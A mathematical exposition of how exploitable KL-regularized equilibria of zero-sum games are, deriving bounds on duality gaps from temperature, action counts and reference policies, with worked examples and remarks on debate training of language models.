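# How exploitable KL-regularized equilibria of zero-sum games are at a given regularization strength

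## Regularized zero-sum games and how distance from Nash play is measured

A KL-regularized equilibrium is the pair of policies that two opponents in a zero-sum game reach when each tries to win but is also penalized for departing from a fixed reference policy. The penalty makes the game easier to solve and keeps play close to familiar behavior, such as human moves or the output of a pretrained language model. It also moves both players away from optimal play in the unpenalized game. An opponent who isn't penalized may be able to profit from this, by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty, the number of actions and the reference policy.

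Exploitability matters for debate, a way of training language models in which two models argue before a judge whose verdict sets their rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave one side a reward r and the other 1 − r. Such competitive training often includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) applies this penalty to both players. It would be useful to know how much an opponent without the penalty could gain against debaters trained with it.

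### Payoffs, policies and the value of a game

A two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions can be written as a payoff matrix A. The row player picks a row and the column player simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the amount the column player pays the row player. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and nothing if they differ.

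| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Row shows tails | 0 | 1 |

One can also give the column player a payoff of 1 minus the entry. The two payoffs then sum to one instead of zero, as in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, and the equilibria stay the same.

A player who always shows heads loses to anyone who notices, so players randomize. A mixed strategy, or policy, is a probability distribution over actions. The row player's policy is μ and the column player's is ν. The average payoff is μᵀAν, the sum of the entries in the payoff table A, each multiplied by the probability that play lands on it. If the row player shows heads with probability x and the column player with probability y, the average payoff is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

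A best response is a policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. Because the average payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, some single action always does as well as any mixture. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through examples of this. Against a column player who shows heads 70% of the time, the row player does best by always showing heads, which earns 0.7 on average.

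A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. Matching pennies has exactly one, with both players at 50/50. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value v such that the row player has a policy that guarantees an average payoff of at least v whatever the opponent does, and the column player has a policy that keeps the row player's average payoff to at most v. In matching pennies, v is 1/2. Other zero-sum games can have infinitely many Nash equilibria, but all equilibria of a given game have the same value. Together they make up the game's Nash set.

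### Adding the penalty

The penalty needs a measure of how far one policy lies from another. Start with entropy, H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) ln μ(a), which measures how spread out a policy is. It is zero for a player who always takes the same action and ln n for one who chooses uniformly among n actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of entropy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of μ from a reference ρ is

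KL(μ‖ρ) = Σ μ(a) ln(μ(a)/ρ(a)).

The KL divergence of a player's policy from the reference policy is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the player always takes a single action, to which the reference policy gives probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). This is about 2.3 nats when p is one in ten and 13.8 nats when p is one in a million.

The regularized game replaces the average payoff by

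μᵀAν − τ KL(μ‖ρ₁) + τ KL(ν‖ρ₂),

which the row player maximizes over μ and the column player minimizes over ν. (The second penalty carries a plus sign because the column player wants the total to be small.) Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, study exactly this objective. The weight τ is the temperature. With a uniform reference over n actions, KL(μ‖ρ) equals ln n − H(μ), so a penalty for leaving the uniform policy amounts to a bonus for entropy, apart from a constant that affects nobody's choices.

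A temperature means little without the scale of the payoffs. Equilibrium play depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so doubling both leaves behavior unchanged (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025, *Blind Inverse Game Theory*). For example, Garrido-Merchán gives matching pennies payoffs of +1 and −1, twice the range of the version with payoffs 0 and 1, so a temperature of 0.2 in the first corresponds to 0.1 in the second.

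For any τ above zero, the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, even where the Nash set is infinite. This follows from the strict convexity of KL divergence, which means that the average of two different policies diverges from ρ by less than the two policies do on average. Suppose two equilibria had different row policies. In any zero-sum game, the row policy from one equilibrium is also optimal against the column policy from the other, so both row policies would be optimal against the same opponent. But their average would earn the average of their payoffs and incur less than the average of their penalties, so neither could be optimal. The same argument covers the column player. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) quantifies the effect. The payoff matrix's contributions for the two players cancel, so the curvature that makes the equilibrium unique comes entirely from the penalty and is proportional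 to its weight. At a low temperature, the equilibrium is therefore still unique, but only weakly determined.

### The softmax form

The equilibrium has an explicit shape. Hold ν fixed and write q(a) for the average payoff of action a against it. The row player maximizes Σ μ(a)[q(a) − τ ln(μ(a)/ρ₁(a))]. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another must bring no gain, and this forces q(a) − τ ln(μ(a)/ρ₁(a)) to take the same value for every action. Solving for μ(a), and doing likewise for the column player, gives

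μ(a) ∝ ρ₁(a) exp(q(a)/τ) and ν(b) ∝ ρ₂(b) exp(−c(b)/τ),

where c(b) is what column action b pays out on average against μ. Each policy enters the other's averages, so the pair must satisfy both equations together, and in most games one has to find it numerically. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) uses this form for a second proof of uniqueness with uniform references: add up how far each player's policy diverges from its own softmax response, and the total is a strictly convex function with a single lowest point.

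If one action earns 0.1 more than another, its odds against the other are the reference odds multiplied by e when τ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when τ is 0.01. Every action with positive reference probability keeps some probability, but an action with zero reference probability is never played, however good it is, because the penalty on it is infinite.

As τ goes to infinity, the exponents go to zero and both players' strategies approach their references. As τ goes to zero, the pair approaches the Nash set, provided the references give every action positive probability. Garrido-Merchán traces this path with uniform references for a game in which the row player's payoffs are 2 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second. At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose their first action with probability 0.4. The row and column players' probabilities of choosing it are 0.489 and 0.391 at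 τ = 1, 0.418 and 0.387 at τ = 0.2, and 0.401 and 0.399 at τ = 0.01.

With uniform references, the regularized equilibrium is the logit quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In it, players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) traces the idea to players who maximize exactly but whose payoffs include Gumbel-distributed random noise, which leads to the same behavior. Nayak and colleagues also use the name when the references are not uniform.

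### Shortfall, vulnerability and the duality gap

Take any pair of policies (μ, ν), in equilibrium or not. The row player's shortfall is what that player could gain, in original payoff and free of any penalty, by switching to a best response while the column player stays put: the maximum of μ′ᵀAν over all policies μ′, minus μᵀAν. The column player's shortfall is μᵀAν minus the minimum of μᵀAν′ over all ν′. In the sum of the two the actual payoff cancels, and what remains is the duality gap,

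max over μ′ of μ′ᵀAν − min over ν′ of μᵀAν′.

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly on the Nash set.

A player's vulnerability depends only on their own policy. For the row player, it is v minus the minimum of μᵀAν′ over ν′, which is how far below the value of the game a perfectly informed opponent can push the policy's payoff. The two players' vulnerabilities also add up to the duality gap, because v cancels in the sum just as the actual payoff does when the shortfalls are added. But a player's shortfall and vulnerability can be quite different, because the shortfall also depends on the opponent's current policy.

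Matching pennies with uniform references cannot illustrate any of this, because 50/50 is then the regularized equilibrium at every temperature and the gap is always zero. Suppose instead that the row player's reference shows heads 90% of the time while the column player's stays uniform. Solving the two softmax equations numerically gives these equilibria:

| τ | Row shows heads | Column shows heads | Row's shortfall | Column's shortfall | Duality gap |
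|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.326 | 0.301 | 0.237 | 0.538 |
| 0.1 | 0.521 | 0.394 | 0.110 | 0.017 | 0.127 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.011 | 0.0002 | 0.011 |

The gap is larger at τ = 1 than at infinite temperature, so lowering the temperature does not always make a pair of policies less exploitable. At τ = 1 the regularization is weak enough for the column player to lean toward tails against an opponent biased toward heads, and that lean is itself exploitable. At low temperatures, the column player's policy ends up away from 50/50, even though the biased reference belongs to the row player. The row player mixes almost evenly only because the column player's lean toward tails offsets the bias toward heads.

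### Two gaps and many names

At τ = 1, the row player in this example could gain 0.301 by always showing tails. In the regularized game, that switch would lower the player's payoff, because showing only tails has a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, which subtracts 2.3 from the payoff. The regularized duality gap includes this penalty because it uses the duality gap's formula with the penalized objective in place of μᵀAν. Cen and colleagues define both gaps and use separate notation for them. The regularized gap is zero by construction at a regularized equilibrium, so it is zero in every line of the table above, no matter how much an unpenalized opponent could win there.

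The regularized gap is therefore a good test of whether a learning algorithm has reached its target, but it does not measure how the target fares against an unrestricted opponent. Its usual names obscure this difference. Nayak and colleagues interpret their regularized gap as "total exploitability". *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) presents its gap as a measure of how exploitable a policy is by optimal adversaries, though the penalty applies to these adversaries too. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) introduces a "regularized exploitability" and later calls it just "exploitability". *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) uses "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium" to refer to the regularized game whenever the penalty is included. Garrido-Merchán recommends computing exploitability on the unregularized game, and both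 *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) and *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) do so when they bound the exploitability of a regularized equilibrium.

Definitions also differ within the original game. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the full sum, while *The Harder Path* (2025), by Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, calls it the "exploitability gap". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" for half of it, as does *Approximate exploitability* (2020). *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the larger of the two players' terms in the sum. The "exploitability" of the pair of policies at τ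 = 1 in the table could therefore be reported as 0.538, 0.269, 0.364 or 0, depending on the definition. From here on, "duality gap" without an adjective means the full sum in original payoffs, which is 0.538 for this pair.

Symbols also vary between papers. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses τ for the reference policy and λ for the weight on the penalty, but the quantal response literature uses λ for the inverse of the temperature. A large λ therefore means heavy regularization in that paper and almost none in the quantal response literature. The letter η is also used in both ways.

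| Work | Weight on the penalty | Reference policy | Play approaches the Nash set as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | τ | uniform | τ → 0 |
| Virk and colleagues | τ | uniform | τ → 0 |
| Garrido-Merchán | 1/λ | uniform | λ → ∞ |
| *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* | λ₁, λ₂ (one per player) | τ₁, τ₂ | λ₁, λ₂ → 0 |
| Nayak and colleagues | β | μ_ref, ν_ref | β → 0 |
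| *Incentivize without Bonus* | β | μ_ref, ν_ref | β → 0 |
| *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* | α | ρ | α → 0 |
| *Beyond Pessimism* | 1/η | π_ref | η → ∞ |
| *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* | η | π^M, the "magnet" | η → 0 |

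## The general bound: temperature times the logarithm of the number of actions

If the row player has m actions, the column player has n, and both references are uniform, the duality gap at a regularized equilibrium with temperature τ is at most τ(ln m + ln n), whatever the payoffs are. Going from ten actions per player to a million only multiplies this bound by six. With other references, the logarithms are replaced by quantities that are larger when the references give less probability to good actions.

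One proof of the bound compares the regularized game with the original and also covers policies that are only close to the regularized equilibrium. Another starts from the softmax form of the equilibrium and gives each player's exact shortfall.

### Comparing the penalized game with the original

Write f(μ, ν) for the average payoff μᵀAν, and F(μ, ν) for the same payoff with entropy bonuses, μᵀAν + τH(μ) − τH(ν). Cen and colleagues start from the fact that entropy over m actions lies between 0 and ln m. The bonuses therefore change the payoff of any pair of policies by at most τ(ln m + ln n). The duality gap is a difference between two payoffs, and the bonuses can move each of them by up to τ(ln m + ln n), so

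duality gap ≤ regularized gap + 2τ(ln m + ln n).

At the regularized equilibrium the regularized gap is zero, and only the second term remains.

This is why Cen and colleagues set τ = (ε/4)/(ln m + ln n) when they want a duality gap of at most ε. The second term is then ε/2, and the other half allows for stopping their algorithm before it reaches the equilibrium exactly. For a gap of 0.1, the rule gives a temperature of about 0.0054 with ten actions per player and about 0.0009 with a million.

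They use similar accounting for a column player who faces an arbitrary opponent over many rounds. The player's regret is how much more they have lost than the best fixed policy would have lost in hindsight. Regret in original payoffs exceeds regret in the penalized game by at most 2τ ln n per round. (The difference comes from two entropies that each lie between 0 and ln n, so τ ln n would do.)

The factor of two in the bound on the duality gap is also avoidable. Let μ′ and ν′ be best responses that each consist of a single action, so that their entropy is zero. Writing out the bonuses gives

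f(μ′, ν) − f(μ, ν′) = F(μ′, ν) − F(μ, ν′) + τH(μ) + τH(ν).

The left side is the duality gap, and the difference between the two F terms is at most the regularized gap. So for any pair of policies,

duality gap ≤ regularized gap + τ[H(μ) + H(ν)].

The cruder argument uses the maximum possible entropy for all four policies, although the two best responses have zero entropy. The sharper version gives a bound of τ(ln m + ln n) at the regularized equilibrium. Cen and colleagues illustrate their algorithms on random 100 × 100 matrices with entries between −1 and 1, in one case at τ = 0.01. In that case, the sharper version lowers the bound for the exact regularized equilibrium from 0.18 to 0.09.

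### The exact shortfall at equilibrium

A bound based on entropy alone still overstates the gap. In matching pennies with uniform references, each player's equilibrium strategy has ln 2 nats of entropy, so the bound is 1.39τ. But both players play 50/50 and neither can gain by deviating, so the gap is zero. The softmax condition explains the difference.

At the regularized equilibrium, q(a) − τ ln(μ(a)/ρ(a)) takes the same value for every action of the row player. Call that value c. Then:

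- The best response earns max q(a) = c + τ max ln(μ(a)/ρ(a)).
- The equilibrium policy earns Σ μ(a)q(a) = c + τ KL(μ‖ρ).
- Subtracting, the shortfall is τ[max ln(μ(a)/ρ(a)) − KL(μ‖ρ)].

This identity follows directly from the equilibrium condition. It requires a reference that gives every action positive probability, since otherwise the best response might be an action the player never plays. The column player's shortfall has the same form, with that player's own policy and reference, and their own temperature if the two players' temperatures differ.

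The ratio μ(a)/ρ(a) is the factor by which the player raises or lowers an action's probability from the reference, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm. In the matching pennies example with a reference of 90% heads, the row player at τ = 1 raises the probability of tails from 0.1 to 0.136. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.308 and the KL divergence is 0.007, so the shortfall, which is their difference, is 0.301.

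With a uniform reference, ln(μ(a)/ρ(a)) is ln μ(a) + ln m and the divergence is ln m − H(μ). The ln m terms cancel, leaving

shortfall = τ[H(μ) − H_min(μ)], where H_min(μ) = −ln max μ(a).

H_min is the min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely action and never exceeds the Shannon entropy H. In the same matching pennies example, the column player has a uniform reference and plays tails 67.4% of the time at τ = 1. That policy has entropy 0.631 nats and min-entropy 0.394 nats, so the shortfall is 0.237.

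Since entropy is at most ln m and min-entropy is at least zero, the shortfall is at most τ ln m. Adding the column player's bound of τ ln n gives τ(ln m + ln n) again. The shortfall is zero when the policy is uniform, because both entropies are then ln m. It is also close to zero when the player almost always takes one action, because both entropies are then close to zero.

A shortfall near τ ln m would require a policy that has high entropy and also a single very likely action, and these requirements conflict. If the likeliest action has probability p, entropy is greatest when the remaining m − 1 actions share the rest equally. The difference between the two entropies is then

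(1 − p) ln[(m − 1)p/(1 − p)].

For ten actions this peaks at 1.10 nats, when p is about 0.48, compared with ln 10 ≈ 2.30. For a million actions the peak is about 10.5 nats, compared with a logarithm of 13.8. The simple bound is therefore too high by at least a factor of two for ten actions, and by a smaller factor for very large action sets.

The identity also makes it possible to calculate the duality gap from the equilibrium policies, the references and the temperature, without knowing the payoff matrix. This works because the relative probabilities of the actions already show how much better one action is than another.

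If the column player drops the penalty and plays a best response while the row player keeps the same strategy, the column player's gain over its payoff at the regularized equilibrium equals its shortfall. With a uniform reference, this gain is therefore at most τ ln n, whatever the number of rows. The row player's vulnerability is measured from the value of the game instead and can be larger, but it never exceeds the duality gap and so is at most τ(ln m + ln n).

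### Ten actions a side

When each player has ten actions, both reference strategies are uniform and τ = 0.1, the general bound on the duality gap is 0.1 × (ln 10 + ln 10) ≈ 0.46.

To compare this with an actual game, suppose each player has ten actions, one of which is strong. The row player's payoff starts at 1/2, rises by d if the row player chooses their strong action, and falls by d if the column player chooses theirs. The other actions have no effect. Both players always choose their strong action at the Nash equilibrium. At the regularized equilibrium, each player is e^(d/τ) times as likely to choose it as any single alternative.

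| Advantage d | Probability of strong action | Entropy | Min-entropy | Shortfall per player | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.232 | 2.229 | 1.461 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| 0.2 | 0.451 | 1.895 | 0.797 | 0.110 | 0.220 |
| 0.3 | 0.691 | 1.299 | 0.370 | 0.093 | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.345 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.057 |

At d = 0.2, a player misses the strong action 54.9% of the time and loses 0.2 each time, for an average shortfall of 0.110. As the advantage grows relative to the temperature, each mistake loses more but mistakes become rarer, so the average shortfall is greatest when the advantage is about twice the temperature.

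No game with ten actions per player and uniform references can be much worse than the third line, because the peak of 1.10 nats limits each player's shortfall to 0.11 at this temperature. The duality gap is therefore at most about 0.22.

The general bound gives no information once it reaches the largest possible duality gap, which is 1 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If both sides have the same number of actions, τ(ln m + ln n) passes 1 at 149 actions per side when τ = 0.1, and at about 5 × 10²¹ when τ = 0.01.

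### The price of an entropy bonus

The expression τ ln m also limits how much an entropy bonus can inflate a player's apparent payoff. Garrido-Merchán explains this in Example 5.11 (cited in the text as Theorem 5.11) for one player choosing among m actions with fixed payoffs q(a). The player's best achievable total of payoff and entropy bonus is the soft maximum, τ ln Σ exp(q(a)/τ), which exceeds the ordinary maximum by at most τ ln m.

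In Garrido-Merchán's example, the three actions have payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0. The soft maximum is 1.680 at τ = 1 and 1.0007 at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 during training may therefore reduce the reported value by about 0.68 even though the policy has not deteriorated.

The excess and the shortfall are both at most τ ln m, but they are different quantities. The excess is τ times the min-entropy. At τ = 1 the player takes the best action with probability 0.506, so the excess is −ln 0.506 ≈ 0.68. The shortfall is τ times the difference between the entropy and the min-entropy, which in this example gives 0.340 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 therefore raises the player's true average payoff by about 0.34, while the reported value falls by 0.68. The item gives no bound on the exploitability of an equilibrium.

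### Adding up the bound over many moves

In a game with several moves, a penalty usually applies each time a player acts. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* gives a bound for games in which the players make T moves in total, one at a time. The bound again follows from comparing the penalized and original games, with the penalties added up along the path of play.

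If the reference is uniform over k actions, the divergence at any move is at most ln k. The penalties can then change the payoff of a pair of policies by at most τT ln k. The paper defines exploitability as the average of the two shortfalls and concludes that it is at most τT ln k, so the duality gap is at most 2τT ln k.

As in matrix games, this overcounts the penalties. When the row player deviates, only the row player's own penalties can make the original payoff higher than the penalized one, while the column player's penalties can only make it lower. The same holds with the roles swapped when the column player deviates. If each player makes a fixed number of the T moves, every move therefore counts once, and the duality gap is at most τT ln k. A simultaneous game with k actions per player is the case T = 2, with one hidden move each, and the bound is 2τ ln k as before.

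In games with hidden information, such as poker, how the penalties are weighted matters. A decision point in such a game is a set of situations that the acting player cannot tell apart. In *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Kalogiannis and Farina weight the penalty at each decision point in proportion to the probability that both players and chance lead there, so points that play never reaches don't count.

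They use this penalty to prove that certain learning algorithms converge, and it also keeps the comparison argument simple. No path is longer than the height of the game tree, so each player's expected total penalty is at most τ times the height times ln k, where k is now the largest number of actions at any decision point. This bound does not depend on the number of decision points, which can grow exponentially with the height.

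The exact identity for the shortfall does not simply add up in the same way. In a matrix game, switching to another action leaves the opponent's penalty unchanged, but in a longer game it can lead to different later decisions, where both players' penalties may differ.

In Kalogiannis and Farina's games, the only payoff comes at the end and is between 0 and 1, so the amount at stake stays fixed while the bound grows with the number of moves. At τ = 0.01 with ten actions per move, a game of 20 moves has a bound of 0.46, the same as the single-move example at τ = 0.1. From 44 moves on, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

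### Discounted games

A discounted Markov game has no fixed end. Both players act in the current state, receive a reward, and move to a new state that may depend on their actions. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. These weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which replaces the number of moves. Cen and colleagues show that the entropy bonuses change the value of any pair of policies by at most τ(ln m + ln n)/(1 − γ). To keep the duality gap below ε, they set τ on the order of (1 − γ)ε/ln m, assuming the row player has at least as many actions as the column player.

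A more precise version comes from Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. The bonuses can raise the value of a pair of policies by at most τ ln m/(1 − γ) and lower it by at most τ ln n/(1 − γ). When the row player deviates, the original payoff can exceed the penalized one only by the second amount. When the column player deviates, it can fall short only by the first. Together these give a duality gap of at most

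τ(ln m + ln n)/(1 − γ)

at the regularized equilibrium.

The same lemma in Zeng and colleagues also bounds how far regularization can move the equilibrium value, but this bound lacks the factor 1/(1 − γ) and cannot be right as printed. If all rewards are zero and only the row player has a choice, the regularized equilibrium value is τ ln m/(1 − γ), which exceeds the printed bound of τ ln m.

Dividing by 1 − γ increases the bound, but total rewards grow by the same factor when the players can earn a reward at every step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, the total can reach 100. At τ = 0.01 with ten actions per player, the bound is 4.6, or 4.6% of that range, the same percentage as in a single-move game at that temperature. In a game that gives only a single reward of at most 1, the bound still grows because the players incur penalties at every step, but the total reward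 is still at most 1.

### When the number of states enters

None of these bounds depends on the number of states, but a bound does when the entropy bonus applies to the states a player visits as well as the actions they take. In a convex Markov game, a player's payoff can be any continuous concave function of the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time they spend taking each action in each state. This allows goals that a sum of rewards cannot express, such as visiting many different states.

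Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, add τ times the entropy of the occupancy measure to each player's payoff. With |S| states and |A| actions for a player, they prove that

shortfall ≤ τ ln(|S||A|) + √2 ‖g‖.

Here g is the part of the payoff gradient, including the bonus, that lies along directions in which the player can change the occupancy measure. If g is zero, no change can improve the player's penalized payoff, because that payoff is concave in the player's own occupancy measure. At an exact regularized equilibrium where every state–action pair has positive occupancy, only the first term remains.

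The additional ln|S| arises because the entropy of an occupancy measure is the entropy of the states visited, which can be as large as ln|S|, plus the average entropy of the actions taken in them. There is no division by 1 − γ because the occupancy measure sums to one. Cen and colleagues simulate a game with 100 states and 20 actions per player, for which ln(|S||A|) is 7.6 and ln|A| is 3.0.

Gemp and colleagues define exploitability as the largest shortfall of any player, so bounding the duality gap of a two-player zero-sum game requires adding the two players' bounds. Their theorem also covers games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. With a single state and g = 0, it gives the familiar bound τ ln|A|.

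### Counting whole sequences

A player who makes L choices in a row, with k options each time, has k^L possible sequences. Treating each sequence as a single action in a matrix game gives a bound of τ ln(k^L) = τL ln k on that player's shortfall. Adding up a bound of τ ln k for each choice gives the same result. With ten options and 20 choices there are 10²⁰ sequences, but the logarithm of that number is only about 46. Doubling the number of choices squares the number of sequences but only doubles the bound.

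The penalties agree as well, because the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences equals the expected sum of the divergences at the individual choices. If nothing happens between one choice and the next, a penalty on the whole sequence and a penalty at each step define the same game, provided both use the same τ. Dividing the summed penalty by the sequence length L lowers the temperature by a factor of L.

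The bound should count sequences of a player's own moves rather than strategies. If the opponent moves in between, a strategy has to specify a choice for every possible reply. Suppose a player moves three times with ten options each, and sees one of ten replies after the first and second moves. There are 1,000 sequences of the player's own moves. A strategy has to cover 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 situations, so there are 10¹¹¹ strategies. The logarithm of the number of sequences is 6.9, and the logarithm of the number of strategies is about 256. For the same game and the same τ, an entropy bonus on the choice of a strategy would therefore give a bound 37 times larger than a bonus at each move.

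## Bounds that depend on the reference policy

With a uniform reference over m actions, always playing any one action has a KL divergence of ln m nats from the reference, so the number of actions determines the bound. With other references, the divergence is smaller for actions the reference makes more likely. Nayak and colleagues describe a reference as encoding prior knowledge about good actions, and a sufficiently informed reference can make the equilibrium hard to exploit even with millions of actions. A reference that assigns zero probability to an important action can leave the equilibrium exploitable at every temperature.

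### Two theorems on policy-regularized hedge

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* gives two bounds for arbitrary references. They concern an algorithm called policy-regularized hedge, or piKL-hedge. Hedge is a method for repeated play in which a player favors actions that would have done well in past rounds. The regularized version also pulls the player toward a reference ρ. In round t it chooses action a with probability proportional to

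exp{[η C(a) + tτη ln ρ(a)] / (1 + tτη)},

where C(a) is the total payoff that a would have earned so far and η is a learning rate. As t grows, this approaches ρ(a) exp(q(a)/τ), with q(a) now the average past payoff of a, which is the softmax form of the regularized equilibrium.

The first theorem is that, in the limit, the KL divergence of a player's average policy from the reference policy ρ is at most D/τ, where D is the payoff range. This bound holds for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum.

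The second theorem bounds exploitability in two-player zero-sum games. Let β be the largest value of ln(1/ρ(a)) over a player's actions, which is the KL divergence, in nats, between always playing the action least likely under ρ and ρ itself. Then any limit of the average policies is almost surely a max(τ₁β₁, τ₂β₂)-approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, meaning that neither player can gain more than that amount by deviating. The subscripts denote the players, who may have different temperatures and references. The duality gap is at most τ₁β₁ + τ₂β₂, which is again τ(ln m + ln n) when the references are uniform and the temperatures are equal.

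The limit is the regularized equilibrium, since there is only one. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) proved that the players' current policies converge to this equilibrium too, not just their average policies. Their regret bound holds for any learning rate, while the original analysis needed a small one.

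### How far play can move from the reference

The first theorem has a short proof at the equilibrium. A player could play the reference policy ρ, which has no penalty, so the equilibrium policy μ must earn at least as much as ρ after subtracting its penalty. The penalty τKL(μ‖ρ) therefore cannot exceed the difference in payoff between the two policies, which is at most D.

The paper's proof makes the same comparison over many rounds, using regret and the convexity of KL divergence. The printed version drops the penalty on the comparison policy, which moves the inequality in the wrong direction. Using the reference policy as the comparison policy makes that penalty zero and gives the stated result.

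A radius of D/τ is large at low temperatures. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, it is 10 nats, so a policy within it can always take an action that the reference chooses with probability 1 in 20,000. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) apply piKL to language models' answers and cite this radius as a guarantee that the answers stay reasonable. The guarantee is weak unless the temperature is high or unreasonable answers are extremely rare under the reference.

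At high temperatures the radius is too large for a different reason. Hold the opponent's policy fixed and let s = 1/τ rise from zero. The divergence from the reference then grows at a rate of s times the variance of q(a) under the current policy, and that variance is at most D²/4. Integrating gives

KL(μ‖ρ) ≤ D²/(8τ²),

which is smaller than D/τ whenever τ is above D/8. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and τ = 1, it lowers the radius from 1 nat to 0.125. In the matching pennies example with a biased row reference, the column player's actual divergence at τ = 1 is 0.062 nats.

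### What the exploitability proof gives away

Let (μ, ν) be the regularized equilibrium and let the row player deviate to μ′. The gain is μ′ᵀAν − μᵀAν, in original payoff. The proof bounds it in four steps:

1. No deviation raises the penalized payoff, so the gain is at most τKL(μ′‖ρ) − τKL(μ‖ρ).
2. Dropping the second term leaves τKL(μ′‖ρ).
3. This equals τ Σ μ′(a) ln(1/ρ(a)) − τH(μ′). Dropping the entropy leaves the sum.
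4. The sum is an average of costs, so it is at most τ times the largest cost, which is τβ.

Step 3 holds with equality when the best response is a single action, because its entropy is zero. Step 2 drops the equilibrium policy's own penalty, which the exact shortfall identity keeps. Step 4 usually loosens the bound the most, because it computes the deviator's penalty as if they played the rarest action, even if nobody would want to play it.

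Suppose a reference learned from human chess games assigns probability one in a billion to resigning in a winning position. Then β is at least 20.7, and at τ = 0.05 the bound is at least 1.04, which exceeds the payoff range if a loss counts 0 and a win 1. If the best move has a reference probability of 0.2, stopping after step 3 gives a bound of 0.05 × ln 5 ≈ 0.08. Forbidding resignation could greatly reduce β while hardly changing the game.

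The general form of this improvement is

shortfall ≤ τ ln(1/ρ(a*)),

where a* is any best response to the opponent's equilibrium policy. The drawback is that one has to know something about a*, while β depends only on the reference. The theorem's bound is available before anyone has solved the game.

### KL budgets and reference mass

Several sharper bounds are elementary consequences of the same equilibrium condition. The softmax form gives the exact gain from any deviation:

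gain = τ[KL(μ′‖ρ) − KL(μ‖ρ) − KL(μ′‖μ)].

The derivation is the same as for the exact shortfall, except that the deviator earns c + τ[KL(μ′‖ρ) − KL(μ′‖μ)] instead of the best response's payoff. The deviator therefore gains τ[KL(μ′‖ρ) − KL(μ′‖μ) − KL(μ‖ρ)]. The two subtracted divergences are never negative, so a deviation with KL(μ′‖ρ) ≤ K gains at most τK.

Both τ and ρ belong to the player who deviates. Calculating how much an attacker could gain against a fixed defender therefore requires the temperature and reference policy used for the attacker in the equilibrium. The defender's reference policy affects the equilibrium payoff, relative to which the gain is measured.

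Let S be a set of actions with total probability p under the reference policy ρ. A player can deviate by playing ρ conditioned on S, which means drawing from ρ until the draw lands in S. This multiplies the probability of each action in S by 1/p, so the deviation's KL divergence from ρ is ln(1/p), and the player gains at most τ ln(1/p).

The number of actions inside or outside S doesn't affect the bound. If 100 replies are equally good and each has reference probability 0.0001, their total reference probability is 1%, and choosing uniformly among them gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference policy. A bound based on the single most likely reply would use 9.2 nats for the same payoff.

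The argument also works when replies are only nearly as good as the best. Let p_ε be the reference mass of all actions that earn within ε of the best response. Conditioning on them loses at most ε, so

shortfall ≤ ε + τ ln(1/p_ε)

for every ε ≥ 0, and one can choose the ε that makes the right side smallest.

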